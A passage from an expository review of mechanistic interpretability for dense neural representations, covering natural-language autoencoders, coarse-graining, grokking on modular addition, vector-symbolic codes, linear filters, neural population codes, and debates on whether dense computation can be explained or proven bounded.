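bits, or about 3,600 bits for 4,096 dimensions. Wikipedia text carries around 3.8 bits per token by the measure of Llama-3.1-8B, whose loss on it is 2.6. A description of such an activation would therefore need roughly 950 tokens of ordinary prose, but NLAs write a few short paragraphs. So most of the variance in these activations probably has a shorter description than a round cloud allows. The calculation doesn't show that the short description is sparse, because an uneven spectrum would also reduce the number of bits, and the 20–40% that remains could still be broadband.

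A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, though. The model computes the activation from the preceding text, so a description that paraphrased that text well enough would let a copy of the model produce a similar activation, even if it left out what the model was doing with the text. The reward also doesn't require the description to be meaningful to people, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting away from them to keep it readable.

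They therefore tested some descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to complete the rhyme. The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes awkwardly. This is good evidence that the model was planning its rhyme at the end of the first line, but it supports only the part of the description that they edited.

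NLAs also invent details. For a passage about a dynasty, one might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the theme is usually right even when the specifics are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighboring tokens. The descriptions are most useful for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

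Oracles and NLAs don't need a sparse code, but they use one large, hard-to-understand network to explain another. Their descriptions can be correct without showing which directions carry the information or how the model computes with them, so they may not count as mechanistic explanations.

### Coarse-graining

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, because most of the detail averages out. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme to do something similar for neural networks. The programme borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods for working out how a system's description changes with the level of detail. Each step removes the finest detail (coarse-graining), then rescales what is left to make the new description comparable with the old.

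For example, we can take a long list of independent numbers from the same distribution, replace each pair with its sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and repeat. Each round leaves the variance unchanged, multiplies the mean by $\sqrt{2}$, and halves the excess kurtosis. Physicists call quantities that grow "relevant" and those that shrink "irrelevant". The sparse source from the second section, which is zero 99% of the time, has an excess kurtosis of 97. After ten rounds it is below 0.1, and each remaining number combines 1,024 of the original ones. At that scale, it hardly matters whether the original numbers were sparse or dense.

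If something similar happens in a network, it might be possible to interpret a broadband activation without listing its features. One could explain a few coarse variables individually, treat the rest as noise, and bound how much that noise can change the output. Greenspan and colleagues call this separation of scales. They want guarantees that it holds, or at least a way to detect when it doesn't.

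Most of this is still a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues point to processes that resemble coarse-graining, such as image generators settling the overall composition before the textures, or a "scientist" latent splitting into latents for individual scientists in a wider SAE. They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. There is much less research on tools that would apply the idea to a trained network's internals, and nobody knows what should play the role that distance plays in a gas as the measure of scale in a language model. It could be the length of text over which a property stays constant, the variance of a direction, or some combination.

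Variance alone would be a bad choice of scale. Loss tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that models also use low-energy directions, so these are not irrelevant in the physicists' sense. Conversely, the disconnected directions in GPT-2's MLP can hold a lot of energy without affecting the output. A useful scale would have to depend on how later layers use the activation.

Worst-case guarantees are even harder. In the example with sums, the details average out because the numbers are independent. If all 1,024 numbers in a group are equal, their rescaled sum is 32 times as large as each number and has the same kurtosis, so nothing averages out. A network's small, neglected directions might look independent on ordinary text but line up on an unusual input or one that an attacker chose for that purpose.

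## Which dense codes have been fully explained?

Probes, swaps and written descriptions recover only part of what a dense activation holds. For a few small systems, researchers can explain nearly the whole code: what the numbers stand for, how the system computes them and how they produce the output.

### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The 512 neurons in its MLP respond in periodic stripes across the table of possible inputs, so many are active on any one input and none stands for a particular number.

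To find the structure, they wrote each neuron's activations as a table over all 113 × 113 inputs and split the table into waves with a Fourier transform. (The waves run over the input numbers, not over the neurons.) Of 56 possible frequencies, the network makes real use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the algorithm has three steps:

1. For each frequency, the embedding places $a$ at the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$ on a circle, and does the same for $b$.
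2. The attention and MLP layers multiply the coordinates of the two points together. If the points are $(x_a, y_a)$ and $(x_b, y_b)$, the new point
$$(x_a x_b - y_a y_b,\;\; x_a y_b + y_a x_b)$$
lies on the same circle at the angle $w_k(a+b)$, so its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score that is a weighted sum of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ over the five frequencies.

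Every cosine in the last step equals 1 at the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.9985, which is too close to the right answer's score of 1. With five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is 16 away from the right one, scores 2.6. Its cosines are above 0.94 at frequencies 14, 35 and 42, but its cosine at frequency 52 is −0.65.

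The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. A simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency also explains more than 85% of the variance of 433 of the 512 neurons. The stronger evidence comes from ablations:

| What Nanda and colleagues changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00000024 |
| Kept only ten directions of the MLP's activations, two for each frequency | 0.00000012 |
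| Removed those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Kept only the waves in $a+b$ within the 433 well-fitted neurons | 0.00000006 |

Guessing would give a loss of $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$, so the network does worse than chance when the ten directions are removed and slightly better than normal when only those directions are kept. On a typical input, all ten numbers are non-zero. In the terms of the first section, this is a dense but low-rank code.

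The task's symmetry made the code readable. Adding 1 to $a$ turns each circle by a fixed angle, and the Fourier waves are the functions that behave this simply under shifts. The basis therefore came from the task, so nobody had to find it in the statistics of the activations. The small number of possible inputs also helped, because the researchers could check all 12,769.

### How the spectrum narrows during training

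The network learned its training pairs quickly but got new pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking. Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to see what was happening during this delay. They measured the loss when they kept only the five frequencies, and the training loss when they removed those five.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training data without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them hurt performance more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The circuit was therefore forming well before test accuracy jumped.

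The spectrum narrowed sharply only after that, between passes 9,400 and 14,000. The sizes of the Fourier components in the weights quickly became more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to be smaller and removed the memorised solution once a circuit with smaller weights could do the task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Vikrant Varma and co-authors later developed this idea that the two solutions compete, and correctly predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or go back to memorising.

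### Corrections to the account

The first correction was that the multiplication in step 2 isn't the only way to do the task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied a transformer whose attention is constant, so it can only average the two points. They called the original algorithm the clock and this one the pizza. The average is

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},$$

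with a matching formula for the sine. The direction of the average depends on $a+b$, but its length depends on $a-b$, and it vanishes when the two points are opposite each other. The scores should therefore carry an extra factor of $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of embeddings, the formula with this factor explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy was only 33% with one circle, because of the opposite pairs, and 91% with three.

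Both papers left open how the MLP gets from the average to a wave in $a+b$. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each neuron reads the average at some angle $\phi$ and writes to the output at the angle $2\phi$. The angles are spread roughly evenly round the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c).$$

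Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and these areas add up to the answer, so no single neuron computes it. This is a good example of a dense computation with a short explanation, because the same formula applies however many neurons take part.

Yip and colleagues also explained why the complete scores of such a network look more like a clock's ($R^2$ of 0.98) than a pizza's (0.86). Most neurons carry a weak second wave at twice their main frequency. The main wave contributes nothing for opposite pairs, but the second wave compensates because its contribution in the right direction is largest there.

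The clock and pizza networks now appear to have been similar all along. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons by frequency and ran PCA on each group's inputs to the ReLU. In both the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two components explained over 99% of the variance, and the points filled the same disc. The pattern held across 703 newly trained networks, except in an architecture that receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together. That architecture learns a torus, which takes four dimensions and projects to the disc. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

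Results from other training methods fit this picture, though they don't test it directly. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with several learning rules all scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong's test for telling the two algorithms apart. The original clock scored 0.85 and the pizza 0.17. But the test uses only output scores, and a disc with a correction for opposite pairs could also produce clock-like scores. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator.

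The most complete account covers a simpler network with two layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove that neurons with evenly spread angles cancel one another's noise, and that together they approximate what they call a flawed indicator of the right answer. A short calculation shows the flaw. If the neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, averaging over $\phi$ gives

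$$\tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c) + \tfrac14\cos w(2a-c) + \tfrac14\cos w(2b-c).$$

The sum over all frequencies has a peak at $c = a+b$ and two false peaks, half as high, at $2a$ and $2b$. The network still answers correctly because the true peak is higher. He et al. also show that several frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, and that which one wins depends on the neuron's random initial weights.

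*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a measure of how much of the hidden neurons' variance depends only on $a+b$, which determines the answer. For an ideal neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi))$, I get just 11%. The other 89% cancels when the output layer adds up the neurons, so a method for reconstructing this layer would mostly be reconstructing the part that cancels.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, show that in most architectures the number of frequencies a network uses grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They compare the network's method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of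 candidates, and the right answer is in all the sets. But a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses every available frequency, and nobody knows why adding an embedding or a second layer changes this.

The integral explanation also gives only loose error bounds. When Yip and colleagues used it to bound the MLP's error without running every input, they got 48–70% of the typical output, whereas the true error is 3–5%. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. After years of work on one of the simplest tasks available, researchers have correctly explained the mechanism but can't yet use that explanation to bound the error to within a factor of ten.

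### Vector-symbolic codes

Vector-symbolic codes are harder to read than modular addition if we don't know the rule, because their vectors are random. Tony Plate, Pentti Kanerva and others developed them to store structured facts in a single long vector. To store that an object is red, square and small, we give each role (color, shape, size) and each filler (red, square, small) its own random vector of 1,000 entries, each +1 or −1.

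Adding up the fillers alone isn't enough. A red square with a blue circle would give the same sum as a blue square with a red circle, a problem that *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) calls the superposition catastrophe. The remedy is to bind each filler to its role before adding. In the version that *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) describes, binding means multiplying entry by entry, written $\odot$:

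$$x = r_1 \odot f_1 + r_2 \odot f_2 + r_3 \odot f_3 .$$

To read out the color, we multiply by the color role again. Every entry of $r_1$ squares to 1, so

$$r_1 \odot x = f_1 + r_1 \odot r_2 \odot f_2 + r_1 \odot r_3 \odot f_3 .$$

The last two terms are effectively random vectors. If similarity is the dot product divided by 1,000, the vector for red has a similarity of 1, with noise of $\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.045$. Any other filler has a similarity of 0, with noise of $\sqrt{3/1000} \approx 0.055$. Among 10,000 possible fillers, the most similar wrong one would typically score about 0.21. With 30 pairs in the sum instead of three, that score would rise to about 0.67, and mistakes would start to appear.

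The capacity of some dense codes can be calculated in advance. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) derives how many dimensions four such codes need for tasks like testing whether an item is in a set. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) measures the capacity of eleven implementations by experiment.

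The vector $x$ is dense, with all 1,000 coordinates active, because a sum of three ±1 entries is never zero. It also doesn't resemble any of the vectors it was built from. Its similarity to the vector for red, for example, is 0 apart from noise. But $x$ is sparse in a dictionary that has one direction for every role–filler pair. With 50 roles and 10,000 fillers, the dictionary has 500,000 directions, and only three are active. By the compressed-sensing formula from the second section, about 76 dimensions would be enough to recover those three, so a good enough SAE could in principle find this dictionary.

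It would be a poor explanation, though. The dictionary takes 500 million bits to write down, while the 10,050 role and filler vectors take about 10 million bits, plus one line for the rule. The rule also gives the right vector for pairs that never occurred in the data, whereas an SAE can only learn latents for pairs that did. If fillers can contain bound pairs, the dictionary grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, while the rule stays the same.

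A researcher who had found some of the pair directions could test for such a rule by multiplying, entry by entry, the four pair vectors formed from two roles and two fillers. If the rule holds, the product is 1 in every entry, because each role and each filler appears twice. This test fails if the network's axes have been rotated, but a more general one still works. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) notes that all the common binding operations are equivalent to multiplying by a matrix, so there should be one matrix that turns "color: $f$" into "shape: $f$" for every filler $f$, including fillers not used to fit it.

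These codes are completely understood because people designed them. They prove that a dense vector can have a short explanation, but they are not evidence that trained networks use the same scheme.

### A linear filter with a Gaussian state

In the two previous systems, there was still a set of meaningful directions to find. A Kalman filter shows that an explanation doesn't need one. The filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates changing quantities from noisy measurements, such as a vehicle's position from radar. A linear recurrent network can implement it once its settings have stabilised. The network's state $h$, input $u$ and output $y$ follow

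$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t .$$

If the noise is Gaussian, the state is Gaussian at every time step. After whitening, its distribution is the same in every direction, so by the rotation argument no statistic of the state distinguishes one set of axes from another.

For example, suppose the network tracks two unrelated quantities that each drift at random, with steps of variance 1. The first sensor is poor, with a noise variance of 90, and the second is better, with a noise variance of 2. For a noise variance of $v$, the best filter moves its estimate a fraction $K$ of the way to each new reading, where $K^2/(1-K) = 1/v$. This gives $K = 0.1$ for the poor sensor and 0.5 for the better one. So the network keeps 90% of its old estimate of the first quantity at each step and 50% of its old estimate of the second:

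$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A trained network would be unlikely to keep the two estimates in separate neurons. If its axes are rotated by 45 degrees, for instance, the first matrix becomes

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

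and each neuron now mixes both estimates. But the eigenvalues of $A'$ are 0.7 + 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.2, which are again 0.9 and 0.5.

The same holds for any invertible change of coordinates $T$. If $h' = Th$, the matrices become $A' = TAT^{-1}$, $B' = TB$ and $C' = CT^{-1}$. The eigenvalues are the solutions of $\det(\lambda I - A') = 0$, and

$$\det(\lambda I - TAT^{-1}) = \det(T)\,\det(\lambda I - A)\,\det(T^{-1}) = \det(\lambda I - A).$$

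The effect of an input on the output $j$ steps later doesn't change either, because the factors of $T$ cancel:

$$C'(A')^jB' = CT^{-1}\,(TA^jT^{-1})\,TB = CA^jB .$$

These responses determine everything the network does, since its output is the sum of the responses to all past inputs. The eigenvalues show how long the network retains an input. It retains the poor sensor's readings for longer because it has to average more of them, as the formula for $K$ shows.

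A classical theorem in control theory states that if two such networks give the same responses, and neither has dimensions that the input can't reach or that don't affect the output, they differ only by some $T$. Only the choice of coordinates remains unknown, and it doesn't affect any output. The computation is therefore fully explained, even though the rotation problem prevents us from naming features here.

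In this example, the eigenvectors of $A$ provide one direction for each sensor, even though the activations at a single time step don't. If the sensors were equally noisy, the eigenvectors would no longer identify these directions. Both eigenvalues would be the same, so $A$ would be a multiple of the identity and $TAT^{-1}$ would equal $A$ for every $T$. The explanation would be shorter but just as complete.

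All of this depends on linearity. A network with ReLUs has no single matrix $A$, and so no fixed set of eigenvalues.

### Population codes in the brain

Neuroscientists have studied dense codes for longer than machine-learning researchers have, but have explained them less completely. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and co-authors analysed 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order, then either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

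Many of the neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of task features. One neuron responded to object C when it appeared first, and responded more strongly in the recognition task. Rigotti and co-authors then added noise that removed each neuron's average preference for, say, one task over the other. A decoder could still identify the monkey's task from the whole population, at least later in a trial.

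Such mixtures are useful because a simple readout can compute more from them. Suppose two properties are each coded as +1 or −1, and a downstream neuron should respond only when they are equal. No weighted sum of the two can do this, but a single neuron that responds to their product can. (The vector-symbolic code uses the same product to bind a role to a filler.) After the researchers enlarged the population with resampled neurons, the monkeys' neural responses spanned all 24 dimensions that 24 conditions allow. The responses of simulated neurons that each responded to a single property spanned fewer than eight. The number of dimensions fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task.

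This result explains why a brain area might use a dense, disordered-looking code, and the link with errors suggests that the extra dimensions matter for behavior. But it doesn't explain how the monkeys do the task. A population of random mixtures would also span 24 dimensions, so the result doesn't show which mixtures the readouts use or how the neurons produce them.

Research on the visual cortex gives a similar partial explanation. For *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Carsen Stringer and co-authors showed thousands of natural images to mice while recording about 10,000 neurons. They showed each image at least twice and counted only the variance that repeated across showings. The variance of the $n$-th principal component was proportional to $1/n$. With 1,000 components, the first ten would hold 39% of the variance and the last 900 would hold 31%.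 This spectrum is slightly flatter than those Jha and Reagen found in the feed-forward layers of language models.

Stringer and co-authors also proved that if the spectrum were much flatter, tiny changes in an image could dominate the response. A rough version of the argument treats each component as a wave over the space of images. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the $n$-th wave has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. When the image changes slightly, the energy of the resulting change in the response is proportional to $\sum_n n^{2/d}\lambda_n$, where $\lambda_n$ is the variance of the $n$-th component. If $\lambda_n$ is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the sum is finite only when $\alpha > 1 + 2/d$. Natural images vary in very many ways, so $d$ is large and the limit is close to 1. The mouse's code therefore seems to be about as high-dimensional as it can be while still varying smoothly with the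 image.

The exact exponent is less certain than the general shape. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent near 1 in macaques too, but from only 166 neurons. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* used estimators designed for noisy data with more neurons than trials, and found that two exponents fit the mouse data better than one, with faster decay among the later components. The measured number of dimensions also depends on how many images the animals see. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that in Stringer's data it was about 30 for 32 images and about 1,000 for 2,800.

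Even an exact spectrum would not show what each component represents or how later brain areas use it. Nor could it settle the long-running argument over whether this part of the brain uses a sparse code, because sparse and Gaussian codes can have the same spectrum. According to *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, sparse-coding models successfully predict which edges and orientations individual neurons respond to, but several recent recordings suggest that the responses are neither sparse nor low-dimensional. Evidence against sparsity has to come from measuring how many neurons respond to each image.

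## Does non-sparse computation resist mechanistic explanation in principle?

Modular addition and linear filters show that a dense computation can have a complete explanation, so density alone doesn't rule one out. But those systems are tiny, and the right description came from the task or the equations. Sceptics argue, for several reasons, that nobody could do the same for a large network.

### What must an explanation do?

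*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how neural networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms. Such an explanation has to be faithful to what the network does and shorter than the network itself. It also has to predict the effects of interventions, such as what the output will be if someone deletes a weight or replaces part of an activation.

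An explanation can easily meet some of these requirements without the others. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has a trivial explanation, which is a record of all the arithmetic it performs on a given input. This record is a formal proof of the network's output for that input, but it is neither short nor illuminating.

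*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, describes a less obvious case. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself, so the rules, the training code and a random seed determine every one of its weights. Together they describe the network faithfully and are far shorter than it is. But learning anything about the network from them would mean running the whole training again. An explanation should therefore reduce the work needed to learn about the network, as well as the length of its description.

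None of this requires that a person be able to follow the explanation. Many researchers want that too, but the arguments are clearer if we treat it as a separate requirement.

### If no basis is preferred, are the parts arbitrary?

A mechanistic explanation usually names parts and describes how they interact. If a layer's activations follow a round Gaussian distribution, rotating them leaves the distribution unchanged, so no set of axes fits them better than any other. Any list of parts then looks like the researcher's invention, and there seems to be no fact about how the layer works beyond the raw numbers.

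An explanation can use quantities that don't depend on the choice of axes, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an early component writes to the residual stream along $u$ and a later one reads from it along $v$. The strength of the connection is $v \cdot u$, which doesn't change when the axes are rotated. A diagram of which components drive which others, and how strongly, is therefore the same whatever axes we choose. The eigenvalues of a linear filter and the effect of swapping a whole subspace between two inputs are also the same.

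The arbitrary choice of axes for the residual stream also accounts for only about 0.1% of the information needed to specify the weights of a model like Llama-3.1-8B. The model has 8 billion weights, while a rotation of its 4,096-dimensional stream has $4{,}096 \times 4{,}095 / 2$ free parameters, or about 8.4 million. This comparison doesn't show whether the other 99.9% has a short explanation.

Underdetermination is more serious when quite different mechanisms give identical outputs. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, $a$ and $b$, is on. One unit might detect that at least one input is on, while the other detects that both are and switches the output off. Alternatively, one unit might detect $a$ without $b$ and the other $b$ without $a$, and either could switch the output on. When $a$ and $b$ are both on, both hidden units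 are active in the first version and neither is in the second, so inspecting them shows which mechanism the network uses.

Two explanations differ in substance only if they imply different results for some internal measurement or intervention, and in that case there is a fact about which one is right. Suppose a network's activations form a round Gaussian cloud, and nothing later in the network singles out either of two sets of axes for describing it. Descriptions using the two sets are then equivalent, because every intervention described in one set translates exactly into the other.

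In practice, researchers often stop well before ruling out the alternatives. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Probes, SAEs and even causal tests can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. This is a good criticism of how people establish explanations, but it applies to sparse and dense representations alike.

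### The length of a state and the length of a mechanism

Another argument is that dense activations take too long to describe. Suppose an activation has 1,000 independent Gaussian directions with equal variance. Describing it with an error of 10% of the variance takes at least

$$\frac{1{,}000}{2}\log_2 10 \approx 1{,}660 \text{ bits}.$$

Now suppose the activation is a sum of 50 features from a dictionary of 100,000. Specifying which 50 takes $\log_2 \binom{100{,}000}{50} \approx 620$ bits, and giving their strengths to the same precision adds about 80 if the strengths are Gaussian. The sparse activation needs less than half as many bits.

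A sparse description is easier to read than a dense one because each item has a label, but it isn't always shorter. The difference in length depends on how many features are active, and at about 130 active features the two are equally long.

These figures measure the length of a state's description. A mechanism is a rule for getting from one state to the next, and the length of the rule has little to do with the length of the states. If a layer doubles each of 1,000 dense numbers, every state takes 1,660 bits to describe, but the rule takes one line. A rule can also be much longer than the states it acts on. Suppose a layer receives 20 features that are each on or off, and outputs a single bit that depends on them in an arbitrary way. Each state takes at most 20 bits to describe, but the rule is a table with $2^{20}$, or about a million, entries.

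Fewer than one such table in 1,000 has a description that saves more than ten bits, because there are fewer short descriptions than tables. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) notes that most programs likewise don't reduce to a much smaller abstract structure. It proposes that a network "has an algorithm" only when such a reduction exists, so saying that a particular network has one is a substantial claim.

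This argument is better than the one about states and has nothing to do with density, but there is a partial reply. A table of arbitrary entries doesn't help predict unseen entries, so a network that does well on new inputs must be using some regularity. A language model also stores facts that can't be derived from anything else, such as people's birthdays, so not all of it is compressible. A faithful description must include these facts, but an explanation can treat them as data. The source code of a database program is equally short whether the database holds ten records or ten million, and someone who understands the code understands how the program works.

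This reply is less useful if facts are hard to separate from the procedures that use them, as they may be in a network that stores both in the same weights.

### Many weak effects

Researchers usually explain an output by listing its largest causes and ignoring the rest. This can go wrong even when each ignored cause is tiny. Suppose 10,000 terms of size 0.01 feed into one output. Their sum is typically about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$ in size if their signs are random, but 100 if they all have the same sign. Their energy, the sum of their squares, is 1 in both cases, so measuring energy can't distinguish the two cases.

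Perfect alignment isn't necessary either. If every pair of terms has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum is

$$\sqrt{1 + 9{,}999 \times 0.01} \approx 10 .$$

With 10,000 samples, the sampling error of a correlation is itself about 0.01, so someone who examined the terms in pairs could easily miss a pattern that multiplied the total by ten. Real networks may have this problem. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, removing all the components that a token supposedly didn't need made the predictions considerably worse.

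We can't simply drop small terms, but we can deal with them in other ways. Their sum is easy to measure, even though no single correlation is visible. About 200 samples give its standard deviation to within roughly 5%, and an explanation can then include a line such as "the remaining terms add noise of size 10". The terms may also follow a common rule. In the modular-addition network, every neuron contributes a small part of the answer, and a single integral describes all of them.

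The difficult case for mechanistic explanation is a large number of weak effects that follow no common rule and sometimes add up in the same direction. Such effects are also the main obstacle to coarse-graining. How much of a language model's computation consists of such effects is an empirical question.

### What unstructured noise costs a proof

A guarantee must cover the case where the terms line up, so the person writing the proof must allow for 100 unless they can show that the terms don't line up. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on a small scale. They trained 151 one-layer, attention-only transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the models did so with 99.92% accuracy.

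The mechanism is simple. Attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, so the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The matrix that determines attention is nearly rank-one: its largest singular value is about 7,800 and its second-largest is about 13.

Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof, because it shows which cases don't need checking. They measured each proof's length by the computation needed to check it. They also counted the numbers that each proof leaves unexplained, which one has to read off the model instead of deriving from the explanation.

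| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Separate attention from copying, and check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, but combine two error terms more crudely | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
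| Approximate the direct path from the last number to the output, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

The explanation makes the proof about 67 million times shorter than checking every input, but the guaranteed accuracy falls from 99.92% to 70%, even though the models' actual accuracy is unchanged. The guarantee falls because Gross and colleagues couldn't describe some small leftover terms and had to assume they were as harmful as possible. The direct path in the last row hardly affects the models' answers, yet a crude bound on it eliminates the guarantee.

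Worst-case error bounds also compound. The attention matrix is a product of several matrices, and a rank-one approximation of the product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but the short proof was supposed to save that work. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why such errors stay small.

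*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs of this kind for grading explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, but they set a very high standard. The account of these models is excellent by ordinary tests. For example, deleting the part of the attention computation that depends on position left accuracy at 99.93%. An engineer can explain a radio without proving that its thermal noise never adds up to a voice. A weak bound therefore shows that the leftover terms have no known structure, but it is poor evidence that the explanation is wrong.

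If 10,000 terms of size 0.01 have independent random signs, the chance that their sum exceeds 5 in either direction is below one in 100,000. Someone who is allowed to assume independence can therefore use 5 where a proof has to use 100, the sum if every sign is the same. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing their standard in roughly this way, from the worst case to the typical case.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

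The Alignment Research Center bets that this relaxation can work in general. Its researchers treat terms as independent by default. If that gives the wrong answer, they expect the network's structure to explain why, and they want a method that can take that explanation into account.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that whenever an outrageous-looking coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) notes that the reason has to be a good one. If some 100-digit even number were not the sum of two primes, one could prove this by checking every smaller prime, but there are about $4 \times 10^{97}$ of them. The paper's weaker version of the principle therefore requires a reasonably efficient proof. The record of a network's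 arithmetic is likewise too long to count as a good reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every step can be undone. Each circuit maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. With $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs like a random permutation, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect 1,024 such cases, and the chance of none is about $e^{-1{,}024}$, or one in $10^{445}$. A circuit with this property therefore almost certainly has some structure that causes it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

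According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short hint. Every circuit with the property has a hint that the checker accepts, while 99% of random circuits have no such hint. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The remaining 1% allows for hints that are good evidence but not proofs.

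A trained neural network also has a very surprising property, since it predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights. If surprising properties always have checkable reasons, so does this one, whether the activations are sparse or dense. The center's researchers don't assume that features are linear, and they say they might stop believing that networks are explainable if that general claim were refuted.

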